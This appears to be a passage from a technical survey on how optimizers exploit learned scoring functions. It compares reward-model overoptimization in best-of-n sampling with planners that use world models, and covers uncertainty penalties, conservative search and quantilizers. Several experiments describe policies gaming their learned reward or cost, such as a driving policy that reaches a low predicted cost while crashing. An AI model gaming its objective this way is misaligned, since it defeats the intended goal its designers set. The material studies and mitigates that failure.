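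In a separate test, four reward models each scored 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics problems. None showed a statistically supported downturn when given both the question and the answer, but one did when given only the answer, peaking at $n = 4$ and losing 6 points by $n = 256$. The downturn disappeared when Gui and colleagues put a masked question back in its usual place, so the unusual input format may have caused it. These results do not show what would happen beyond 256 answers.

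Gui and colleagues then chose a cap on $n$ with half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using $n = 32$, the cap added 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points on average over all 65. Soft best-of-n did about as well. The calibration curve predicted where a cap would help with an AUROC of 0.98, and a reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. Unlike ranking accuracy, the curve also indicates which values of $n$ are risky.

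### Penalties for unusual answers

A cap treats every answer alike. Other methods try to avoid the particular answers whose scores are least trustworthy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from *coverage*, which measures how readily the language model produces the answers one hopes to find. For an ideal policy $\pi^*$ and a language model $\pi$, it is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

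and a *lower* number is better. If the ideal policy always gives one answer that the language model gives once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is 1,000.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues prove that any method of choosing answers will, in some cases, fall short of the ideal policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the shortfall in those cases is at least about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with a world model, a low average error therefore does not guarantee a small shortfall.

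Best-of-n can come close to this limit only under a strict form of coverage and with a well-chosen $n$, and it gets worse if $n$ is too large. Huang and colleagues propose a replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts or rejects sampled answers to keep the result close to the language model's usual behavior. They prove that it reaches the limit up to constant factors and doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while their method's accuracy levelled off.

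In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. Their alternative, *caution*, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error as the penalty.

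The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters, an older reward model called OASST, and a penalty trained only on GSM8K. It also applied the penalty to MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and to BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Each entry gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at $n = 512$, in percent.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
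| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model, even though it measures only how familiar an answer is. This result is as much evidence of a weak reward model as of a good penalty.

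Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues show a wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved to 996th. The answer was long and did not give the final number in the required format. The penalty was trained on answers that mostly follow the format, so it could have lowered this one's rank without detecting the mathematical mistake. Planners can similarly penalize plans on which a world model is uncertain.

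### Where the analogy with planning breaks down

Tian and colleagues cite reward-model overoptimization as a parallel to their own results, and expect the same behavior from a planner using any learned model. The parallel holds at a basic level, since in both cases the scoring function is learned and stays fixed during the search, the search favors options that the function overrates, and the true result can rise and then fall while the score keeps improving.

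| | Best-of-n with a reward model | Planner with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A finished answer | A forecast of what a plan will do |
| Where candidates come from | The language model | Usually random action sequences, then variations on the cheapest |
| Effect of a longer search | More draws from the same source | A source that moves towards low predicted cost |
| Evidence of a rise and fall | Clear in Gao and colleagues' tests, in 1 of 65 combinations in Gui and colleagues' | Large on Wall, slight on Cube and TwoRoom in Tian and colleagues' tests |
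| After a bad choice | Usually nothing, unless something checks the answer | A new observation and a new plan |

The source of the candidates probably matters most. Best-of-n chooses among samples from a language model, so it rarely has to score a page of random characters and can return only text the model would plausibly write. A CEM planner starts from random motor commands, and the basic method doesn't require its plans to resemble anything in the recordings. Some planners are closer to best-of-n because they take some of their candidates from a trained policy.

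CEM also moves much further from its starting distribution than best-of-n does. Suppose it narrows the spread of each of the 50 numbers in a Wall plan to a tenth of the original value, without shifting the mean. The KL divergence for each number is then $\ln 10 - 0.495 = 1.81$ nats, or about 90 for the whole plan. Best-of-n would need around $10^{40}$ draws to move that far, whereas CEM scores 9,000 plans in total. Much of this movement may be harmless, since many different plans take the agent to the same place. For that reason, and because Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to a different kind of search, the formula shouldn't be applied to the 90 nats. But the $n$-fold limit on how likely a bad answer can become doesn't apply to a planner that keeps resampling around its best-scoring plans. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is more like CEM, because each update starts from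 the result of the previous one.

Unlike best-of-n, planners can also go wrong because their cost function scores a forecast, which can drift further from reality with each predicted step. A reward model scores the exact text that the user will get, though a longer answer may be harder to judge. A fault in a reward model therefore mostly resembles a badly chosen cost function, which is the second of the two gaps. The planning experiments have mainly measured the first gap, between predicted and realized cost.

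Best-of-n always finds the highest-scoring answer among its draws, so when it gets worse as $n$ grows, the reward model is at fault. A planner can also fail because its search misses the plans its model rates best, as Jia and colleagues found on PushT. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) compares the released planners for three latent world models with a modified CEM that uses the same models, costs and search budget. The modified version avoided 74 of 135 reported failures, so at least 55% of those failures came from the search and at most 45% from faults in the models or costs.

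Replanning gives a planner an advantage over a chatbot, at least where mistakes can be undone, because the planner can use new observations to correct them. A chatbot usually gets no new observation after it returns a persuasive wrong answer. The difference is smaller for a language system that can run its program against tests before returning it.

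## Tests of uncertainty penalties

Language systems can penalize answers unlike those they usually give, and planners can do something similar with unfamiliar plans. Instead of minimizing the predicted cost $\hat J$ alone, the planner minimizes

$$\hat J(\text{plan}) + \lambda\, U(\text{plan}),$$

where $U$ measures how uncertain the world model is about its forecast. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predicted cost the designer will give up for a more certain forecast. Correcting for the optimizer's curse changes which plan wins only if some plans are more uncertain than others, and $U$ is an attempt to find out which ones are.

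An ordinary network doesn't indicate how reliable its forecast is. Most methods therefore compare the predictions of several versions of the model and use their spread as $U$. All the versions fit the recordings, so they should agree on situations like the recorded ones, but they can disagree elsewhere.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. It is the kind that matters here, because a planner finds plans whose predicted cost is too low where the model had little data to learn from. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself and is not a reason to distrust the model. For example, a ball balanced on a ridge may roll either way, and no amount of data would make it predictable.

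### A driving policy learned from 45 minutes of video

*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) tested an uncertainty penalty on highway driving. Cameras on a 30-story building filmed a stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco for 45 minutes, recording 5,596 car trajectories, or about two million time steps. The system had to learn from this data alone, without driving a car.

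The world model takes in the last 20 time steps and an action, and predicts the next time step. Each time step consists of a small overhead picture of the surrounding traffic and the car's position and velocity. An action is a change in speed and steering angle. The cost rises when another car comes within a safety distance, which grows with speed. It also rises when the car overlaps a lane marking, but this term has a fifth of the weight of the proximity term.

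To measure uncertainty, Henaff and colleagues used *dropout*, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. They kept it on after training and made each prediction several times with different units switched off. Each selection, or mask, gives a slightly different network $f_k$, and the uncertainty is the variance across masks, summed over the $d$ numbers in the predicted state:

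$$U = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f_k(s,a)_j\big].$$

They then subtracted the average uncertainty on the training data, divided the result by the standard deviation of that uncertainty, and set negative values to zero. Ordinary driving therefore carries little or no penalty.

The policy was trained inside the model. It started from a recorded point and chose actions for a series of predicted steps. The gradient of the total cost, with $\lambda = 0.5$, was then passed back through the fixed model to update the policy's weights. The policy was tested in a simulator, where it controlled one car among replayed recorded traffic. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

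| Policy | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Average distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy with the lower predicted cost performed worse than the other policy. It also did much worse than a car that kept its speed and direction, which succeeded 16.2% of the time and covered 87 meters. Henaff and colleagues say the policy achieved its low predicted cost by exploiting the model's errors.

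Even with the penalty, about a quarter of the runs failed, while the human drivers in the recordings had no collisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react to the policy's car, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a real road.

### How small a weight reverses the ranking

The two policies have the same total cost when

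$$0.05 + 1081.2\,\lambda = 0.13 + 0.4\,\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{0.08}{1080.8} \approx 0.00007.$$

Any larger weight favors the policy that can drive. Henaff and colleagues used a weight nearly 7,000 times larger, which gives totals of 540.65 and 0.33.

A weight of 0.0001 ranks these two policies correctly, at 0.158 and 0.130, but it may not have been enough for training, which searches among many others. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 100 would have a total cost of 0.06 and beat both, although its forecasts would still be far outside the normal range. The first policy reached an uncertainty of 1,081 because nothing in its training discouraged uncertainty. Once $U$ is part of the objective, the optimizer lowers it too, so a low $U$ is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than it would be for an unoptimized plan.

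The penalty also missed one exploit. Because the safety distance grows with speed, a policy could lower its cost by slowing down. Some policies slowed far too much and then tried to speed up only when another car got close. The recordings include congested traffic, so the model was trained on plenty of slow driving and its uncertainty there was presumably low. The fault was in the cost function, which did not fully match the intended outcome, and a model's uncertainty about its forecasts does not measure that mismatch. Henaff and colleagues prevented the excessive slowing by blocking part of the gradient.

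All this optimization happened in training, and at run time the policy chose actions without searching. We therefore can't infer from the 73.5% how well the same penalty would work inside a planner such as CEM, which optimizes afresh in every situation.

### Ensembles for planning and offline learning

A more common source of $U$ is an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a run-time planner that uses an ensemble of five networks. Each network is trained on its own random resample of the data and predicts a bell curve of possible next states rather than a single state. For every plan that CEM proposes, PETS simulates 20 possible futures, divided among the networks, and averages the rewards.

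PETS averages its networks' predictions without subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Averaging protects less than a penalty would. Suppose one network predicts a reward of 100 for a plan and the other four predict 0. The average is 20, so this plan beats one for which all five networks predict 15. The standard deviation of the first plan's five predictions is 40. Subtracting it would lower that plan's score to −20, and the second plan would win.

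The ensemble still helped. Across four simulated tasks, ensembles of networks that predicted a bell curve of outcomes performed best on all but the simplest, and single networks that predicted one outcome performed worst. But PETS kept acting in the environment and training on the results. If it chose a plan that its model overrated, the next round of training could correct the error, which can't happen when the model is fixed.

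Two algorithms from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, deal with fixed data. Both use a learned model to train a policy from recordings, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward $r$ for each step by a penalty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $u$ is at least as large as the true error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is a lower bound on its real return. This bound holds however hard the optimizer searched for the policy.

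Yu and colleagues also derive a limit on regret. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the real return of a policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon(\pi)$ for the sum of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model, with later steps discounted. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$$

for every alternative $\pi$. An unpenalized search has no such protection, because its regret can depend on the largest error anywhere. Here only the uncertainty along the alternative's own path counts. If the recordings cover one good way of doing the task, the model can be badly wrong about everything else without much harm.

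The guarantee requires an estimate, $u$, that nobody knows how to compute for a large network. Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, and they concede that this "lacks theoretical guarantees". Chua and colleagues had already warned that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data, which is where MOPO most depends on it. Taking the largest of several values makes an underestimate less likely but can't rule one out.

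The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is also hard to choose. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, one version of the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune $\lambda$, but tuning normally requires testing policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

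On 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, the practical version of MOPO still scored higher on average than MBPO, the algorithm it extends, which has no penalty. The averages were 36.7 and 23.5, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 sets but much worse on the other, where it scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0.

An agent trained with the penalty can still go beyond the recorded behavior. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, although the recordings showed it running straight ahead. MBPO, which has no penalty, earned 14 points. MOPO, which uses the penalty, earned 2,531, more than the 2,312 of the best recorded run.

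*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. Four networks predict the next state, and if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated episode goes to a halt state with a large negative reward. The paper also gives an approximate lower bound on real performance, which again depends on correctly identifying where the model is accurate.

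Kidambi and colleagues tested directly whether the boundary prevents overoptimization. Without it, the policy's real return rose at first, but on three of their four robots it then fell quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. The real return rose almost steadily when they used the boundary, and the penalized model never predicted a return far above the real one. This is good evidence that disagreement can be used to stop an optimizer from exploiting a model's errors when the training data are correct and the state is a short list of physical measurements. The latent states of a camera-based planner are much larger and harder to interpret.

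Such penalties remain standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MOPO's formula as the generic form of an uncertainty-penalized reward, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to policies for real robots.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If these penalties work by steering the policy away from model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, and performance collapsed on most of the data sets. Because the simulator has no model uncertainty, all the penalties were zero and the different methods became the same algorithm.

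| Simulated robot | Penalty method, learned model | Same method, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The scores use the same scale as MOPO's and come from recordings of moderately skilled behavior. The penalty method is MOBILE, one of the strongest of its kind.

The collapse starts with the critic. To keep prediction errors from building up, these methods run the model for only a few steps from each recorded state. The agent can reach some states only on the last of those steps. Training uses the critic's estimate for such a state as a target but never corrects it, because the agent never acts from that state. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state and the error spreads to earlier ones. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues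 fixed the collapse by supplying correct values for only these states, which were 0.4% of the states in training.

False rewards from the learned model could not explain the critic's runaway estimates on the benchmark. The rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

Penalties on model uncertainty seem to help with this problem by accident. States at the edge of reach tend to lie far from the recordings, where the networks also disagree most, so a penalty on disagreement keeps the policy away from them. Sims and colleagues propose an alternative, RAVL, which trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate. Essentially the same remedy restored most of the lost performance when Chang and colleagues added a planner to MR.Q.

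MOPO's benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence about model errors than they seem. The learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues still expect uncertainty penalties to be useful where models are worse. Their explanation doesn't apply to planning without a critic, as in the driving experiment, which added up predicted costs, or in planners such as DINO-WM.

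### Filters for latent world models

Uncertainty is harder to detect in a latent world model because an input unlike the training data can produce an ordinary-looking prediction. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a certain region. The model's training data never showed a car entering that region. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the predicted image. A check of the predicted state alone would detect nothing unusual.

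Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty for the state and action together. In one test with the simulated car, a filter based on the familiarity of the predicted state detected 56% of the unsafe states. The same kind of filter detected 87% when it also took the action into account. An ensemble that measured only epistemic uncertainty detected 95%.

UNISafe checks each action that a separate task controller proposes. It treats any prediction that is too uncertain as a failure, just as it does known failures such as a collapsing tower. It has also learned which states still allow the robot to avoid both kinds of failure. If the proposed action would lead to a state that doesn't, UNISafe substitutes a safer action.

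In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened about 38% of the time, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A version that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of its attempts unfinished.

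Half of the original failures remained. UNISafe's threshold is set from held-out recordings, which guarantees that it will seldom flag familiar behavior by mistake, but not that it will detect unfamiliar behavior. Seo and colleagues also caution that a model can be wrong even in familiar situations. The arm's controller hadn't searched for actions that would get past the filter, as a planner does when its objective includes the uncertainty score.

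### Judging a plan by its own forecast

After a CEM search, the predicted cost barely separates failing plans from working ones. Tian and colleagues also tried other scores, using plans from problems the search had solved in an earlier round. The table gives each score's AUROC, where guessing would get 0.5.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
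| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores evaluate the same forecast that the planner has optimized. The planner keeps changing the plan until the predicted final state is close to the encoded goal, which comes from an ordinary image, so the plans it selects tend to have predicted final states that resemble the training data. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the failing plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

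Uncertainty may have been so easy to spot in the driving experiment because the driving cost rewarded distance from other cars and lane markings and did not draw the predictions towards familiar images. A distance-to-goal cost automatically draws them towards familiar images, which hides one of the more obvious signs of a bad forecast.

A useful detector would need far better scores than these. Take the earlier example in which a model badly overrates one plan in 1,000, and suppose a penalty removes 99% of the overrated plans. One plan in 100,000 is still badly overrated after the penalty. A search of 9,000 independent plans then has about a 9% chance of including one, compared with near certainty without the penalty. But if an agent replans ten times, the chance that at least one of its searches includes such a plan is 59%. CEM could do worse, because its plans are not independent.

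### Errors that every model shares

Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble penalty on Wall. They trained four predictors in addition to the released one and penalized plans for which the five predictions differed. The success rate of CEM's final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Retraining on corrected labels raised it to 0.82, so the ensemble recovered about half of the success lost to the model's errors. Stopping the search at its best round would have given 0.56 without any extra networks, and a check that infers the actions from the predicted states reached 0.76.

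A short calculation shows what disagreement leaves out. Write the prediction of model $k$ as the truth plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $v_k$ of its own:

$$f_k = \text{truth} + b + v_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_k - \bar f = v_k - \bar v,$$

where the bars denote averages over the ensemble. The shared error cancels. It can be as large as we like without changing the disagreement, and adding more networks only gives a better estimate of how much the $v_k$ vary.

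The position labels in the Wall recordings were wrong, and every predictor learned from them. If five predictors all forecast that the agent will move half as far as it does, their disagreement is zero even though all five are wrong. MOPO's guarantee fails here too, because it needs an uncertainty estimate at least as large as the error. Tian and colleagues don't explain why the ensemble fell short, but this shared error is the most likely reason. The ensemble's improvement probably came from actions larger than any in the recordings, where the five networks had no data to fit and could extrapolate differently.

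Dropout has the same weakness, perhaps more strongly, since all its masks are applied to a single trained network. Shared errors can also come from sources other than mislabelled data. Models trained on images from one camera all lack whatever the camera didn't capture, and predictors that use the same frozen encoder all miss any distinction it fails to make.

A systematic labelling error is close to the worst case for an ensemble, so the result on Wall probably understates how much disagreement can help when errors come from too little data. Tian and colleagues report the ensemble test only for Wall. The same test on Cube would be more informative, because CEM fails there mostly by combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

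## Tests of conservative planning

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its networks share. A designer can avoid relying on the model's uncertainty by restricting the search, usually to plans that resemble the recordings. The restriction works even when the model is confidently wrong about a strange plan, because the planner can't choose that plan. It also excludes good plans that nobody recorded.

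### Clipping actions to the recorded range

The simplest restriction limits the size of each action. If the largest push in the recordings was 2 units, the planner reduces any larger push to 2. Tian and colleagues tried this with a cross-entropy method (CEM) search on three tasks.

| Task | Success without clipping | Success with clipping | Adversarial rate without | Adversarial rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
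| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the adversarial plans used oversized actions to exploit the mislabelled positions. Judging from the figures, the clipped and ordinary searches each solved about 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but the final plans still solved 77 of those with clipping and 58 without it.

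On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell almost to zero, but success still fell. The clipped search lost almost none of the problems it solved, but it solved only about 141 of 200, compared with 165 for the ordinary search. A low adversarial rate can therefore come from a search that is too restricted to find many working plans.

Clipping changed few actions on Cube, because the planner had mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Something similar could happen with a car. Suppose the recorded drivers turn sharply at low speed and hardly turn at high speed. Clipping would still allow a plan that turns sharply at full speed, because the speed and the steering angle are each within the recorded range, even though the training data contain no examples of the two together.

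### Penalizing unfamiliar trajectories

Boney and colleagues check combinations with a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove noise. They take short windows of recorded observations and actions, add random noise, and train the network $g$ to recover the originals. It should leave a familiar window almost unchanged and pull an unfamiliar one towards the recordings. The planner then maximizes

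$$G(\text{plan}) - \alpha \sum_t \|g(x_t) - x_t\|^2,$$

where $G$ is the predicted total reward, $x_t$ is the window of the plan that starts at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noisy windows have probability density $p$, the ideal denoiser is

$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x).$$

The denoiser moves each window toward denser data. In the driving example, suppose the recorded pairs of speed and steering are normally distributed and lie close to a line, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.1 across it. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the ideal denoiser removes about 1% of a deviation along the line and 50% of a deviation across it. The penalty squares these corrections, so it is about 2,500 times larger for a deviation across the line than for an equally large one along it, whereas clipping could allow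 both.

The unpenalized plan had broken the pressure limit on the simulated chemical reactor. With the penalty, the reactor behaved almost as the model predicted and reached its new production target in about ten hours, much faster than with the conventional controllers that had generated the training data.

On the simulated two-legged runner, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967. Gradient-based planning, which had failed completely without the penalty, reached 12,796. Returns varied by about 3,000 between runs, so the size of CEM's gain is uncertain, but the penalty clearly made gradient-based planning work. The penalty made no noticeable difference on the pole-balancing task, where the planner hadn't exploited the model even without it.

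The autoencoder is another learned network, so a planner might exploit its errors too. Boney and colleagues argue that this won't happen, because the network learns the gradient of the log density rather than the density itself. Their argument applies to a planner that uses $g(x)-x$ directly as a gradient. In their experiments, they instead used the squared correction as a penalty, after finding no benefit from the direct method. With this penalty, a search could in principle find a strange window that the network leaves unchanged and that therefore receives no penalty.

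The penalty also covers only one short window at a time, five steps long for the reactor. A plan made of familiar windows can still be unfamiliar as a whole. Some errors therefore remain possible, but the planner can also do better than its data, as it did on the reactor.

### Searching around a trained policy

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained policy most of the time and plans only when the policy runs into trouble. A learned value function estimates how close the policy is to completing its task. When the estimated progress becomes poor enough, a CEM planner chooses the next few actions and then returns control to the policy.

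The planner doesn't start from random actions. It asks the policy for its next ten actions and searches for variations on them. Ten actions of six numbers each make 60 numbers, but in the recordings 13 directions account for 98% of the variation. If $v_i$ is one of those directions and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the recorded actions along it, the initial samples differ from the policy's plan by

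$$\delta = 0.6 \sum_{i=1}^{13} \sqrt{\lambda_i}\;\varepsilon_i\, v_i,$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The variations are largest where the recorded actions varied most, and they are zero in the other 47 directions. This excludes many of the combinations that clipping would allow. According to Crosby and colleagues, it reduces exploitation of the world model without eliminating it.

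They tested the method on ten simulated tabletop tasks with π0.5, a large general-purpose robot policy, and altered the starting positions so that the policy would fail more often. In 3,000 trials run with and without the planner from the same starting positions, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. It intervened in 94% of the runs that would have failed without it and 16% of those that would have succeeded. It therefore turned about half of the failing runs in which it intervened into successes, and about three in ten of the successful ones into failures.

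Some of this damage came from the value function, which triggered help when the policy didn't need it, and some came from the world model. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Even actions similar to the recorded ones can be wrong for a thin bottle. Success on that task fell by one percentage point.

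A narrower test, on four of the tasks, measured how much the 13 learned directions matter. The policy alone succeeded 65.2% of the time. Adding the planner raised this to 80.9%, and a planner that used smooth random variations instead of the learned directions raised it to 76.2%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the learned directions. Crosby and colleagues did not compare either planner with a search that starts from random actions, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from staying near the policy.

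The method also helped a physical robot arm open a lunchbox with a cloth lid. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials, and with the planner it succeeded in 60% of 50. The planner intervened in 34 of those 50 trials, and 14 of the 34 succeeded. The results don't show how many of the 20 failures came from overrated plans.

### Refining a proposed plan

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example of the problem on PushT, the block-pushing task. A CEM search with LeWorldModel lowered the predicted cost from 4.75, for an expert's recorded actions, to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest.

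Their planner, LEAP, works in three steps:

1. A network that has learned to imitate expert recordings proposes a complete plan of 25 moves. On some tasks, LEAP adds random variations of this plan.
2. A gradient method called L-BFGS, which uses earlier slopes to choose better steps, refines each plan for up to ten rounds.
3. LEAP *projects* each plan onto the admissible controls, which means that it moves any action outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. It then recalculates the costs and carries out the cheapest plan.

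LEAP also adds a term to the usual latent distance in the planner's cost. A small network estimates physical quantities from the last two predicted latent states, and the new term is the squared distance between these estimates and the goal's values. A plan therefore has a low cost only if both distances are small.

| Task | CEM success | LEAP success |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 88% | 90% |
| Cube | 62% | 100% |
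| Reacher | 75% | 89% |
| TwoRoom | 85% | 100% |

The average over the four tasks, with 100 trials each, rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The projection probably contributed little. It limits actions to the range the environment accepts, which may be wider than the range in the recordings. Tian and colleagues found that even clipping to the recorded range didn't help CEM on Cube or TwoRoom. Pham and Bera say the projection does not certify that a plan stays within the data.

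In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the added cost term 91.0%, and the full version 96.5%. The 14-point gain without the cost term came from some mixture of the proposal, the optimizer and the projection, which Pham and Bera did not test separately. The proposal is a likely source, because LEAP solved every Cube problem while refining only one proposed plan at each decision. LEAP also had more information than CEM, since it received the goal's physical quantities as numbers as well as an image.

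A long search may reduce success even when it starts from a good plan. When Pham and Bera increased the refinement from ten rounds to twenty, average success fell from 96.5% to 91.0%. Most of the loss was on Reacher, where success fell from 92% to 78%. CEM also had a high adversarial rate on Reacher in Tian and colleagues' tests. However, Pham and Bera chose ten rounds because it scored best in this comparison, so luck may account for part of the difference.

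### Quantilizers and their bound

These methods don't guarantee a limit on how often the planner will choose a harmful plan, but a *quantilizer* does. It takes plans from a trusted *base distribution*, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The base distribution might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting system as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

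Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction $q$ and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add to 1. A plan in the top fraction gets the probability $D(a)/q$, a plan below it gets zero, and a plan on the boundary gets something in between. So for every plan,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that plan $a$ would do if the agent carried it out. The expected harm is

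$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a careful operator breaks a glass in one plan out of 100,000, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that operator breaks a glass in at most one plan out of 1,000. The rate reaches that limit only if every glass-breaking plan scores in the top 1%. If a glass-breaking plan had the single highest score, a maximizer would choose it every time.

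The bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if the world model is wrong, the cost function rewards the wrong thing, or five networks share an error. It therefore covers both the gap between predicted and realized cost and the gap between realized cost and intended outcome.

A planner could apply the idea by drawing 9,000 plans and choosing one of the best 90 at random. Each plan has at most a 1 in 90 chance of being chosen, so the expected harm is at most $9{,}000/90 = 100$ times the base level. Choosing the best of the 9,000 raises the limit to 9,000 times the base level, and CEM has no such limit.

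In the earlier example where one plan in 1,000 was badly misjudged, a search through 9,000 plans almost always chose a misjudged one. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose a misjudged plan 10% of the time, and its expected true value would be 1.42, slightly better than the 1.37 that the ordinary search reached with its best number of samples.

Best-of-100 has the same 100-fold limit, but its choices average the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.5th for a quantilizer. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

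*When to use quantilization* explains why a penalty on unfamiliar plans can't give this guarantee. A planner that maximizes the score minus a penalty still chooses a single plan, and all the harm could lie in that plan. The same argument applies to the autoencoder penalty and to penalties on model uncertainty. But this is a worst-case argument, and penalties can work well in practice, as they did on the reactor.

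### Where the bound fails

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the recorded operators break a glass in one plan out of 50, the limit at $q = 0.01$ is two broken glasses per plan, which is no protection. The random movements that a planner such as CEM starts from are harmless in a simulated room but would be a poor base distribution in a real kitchen.

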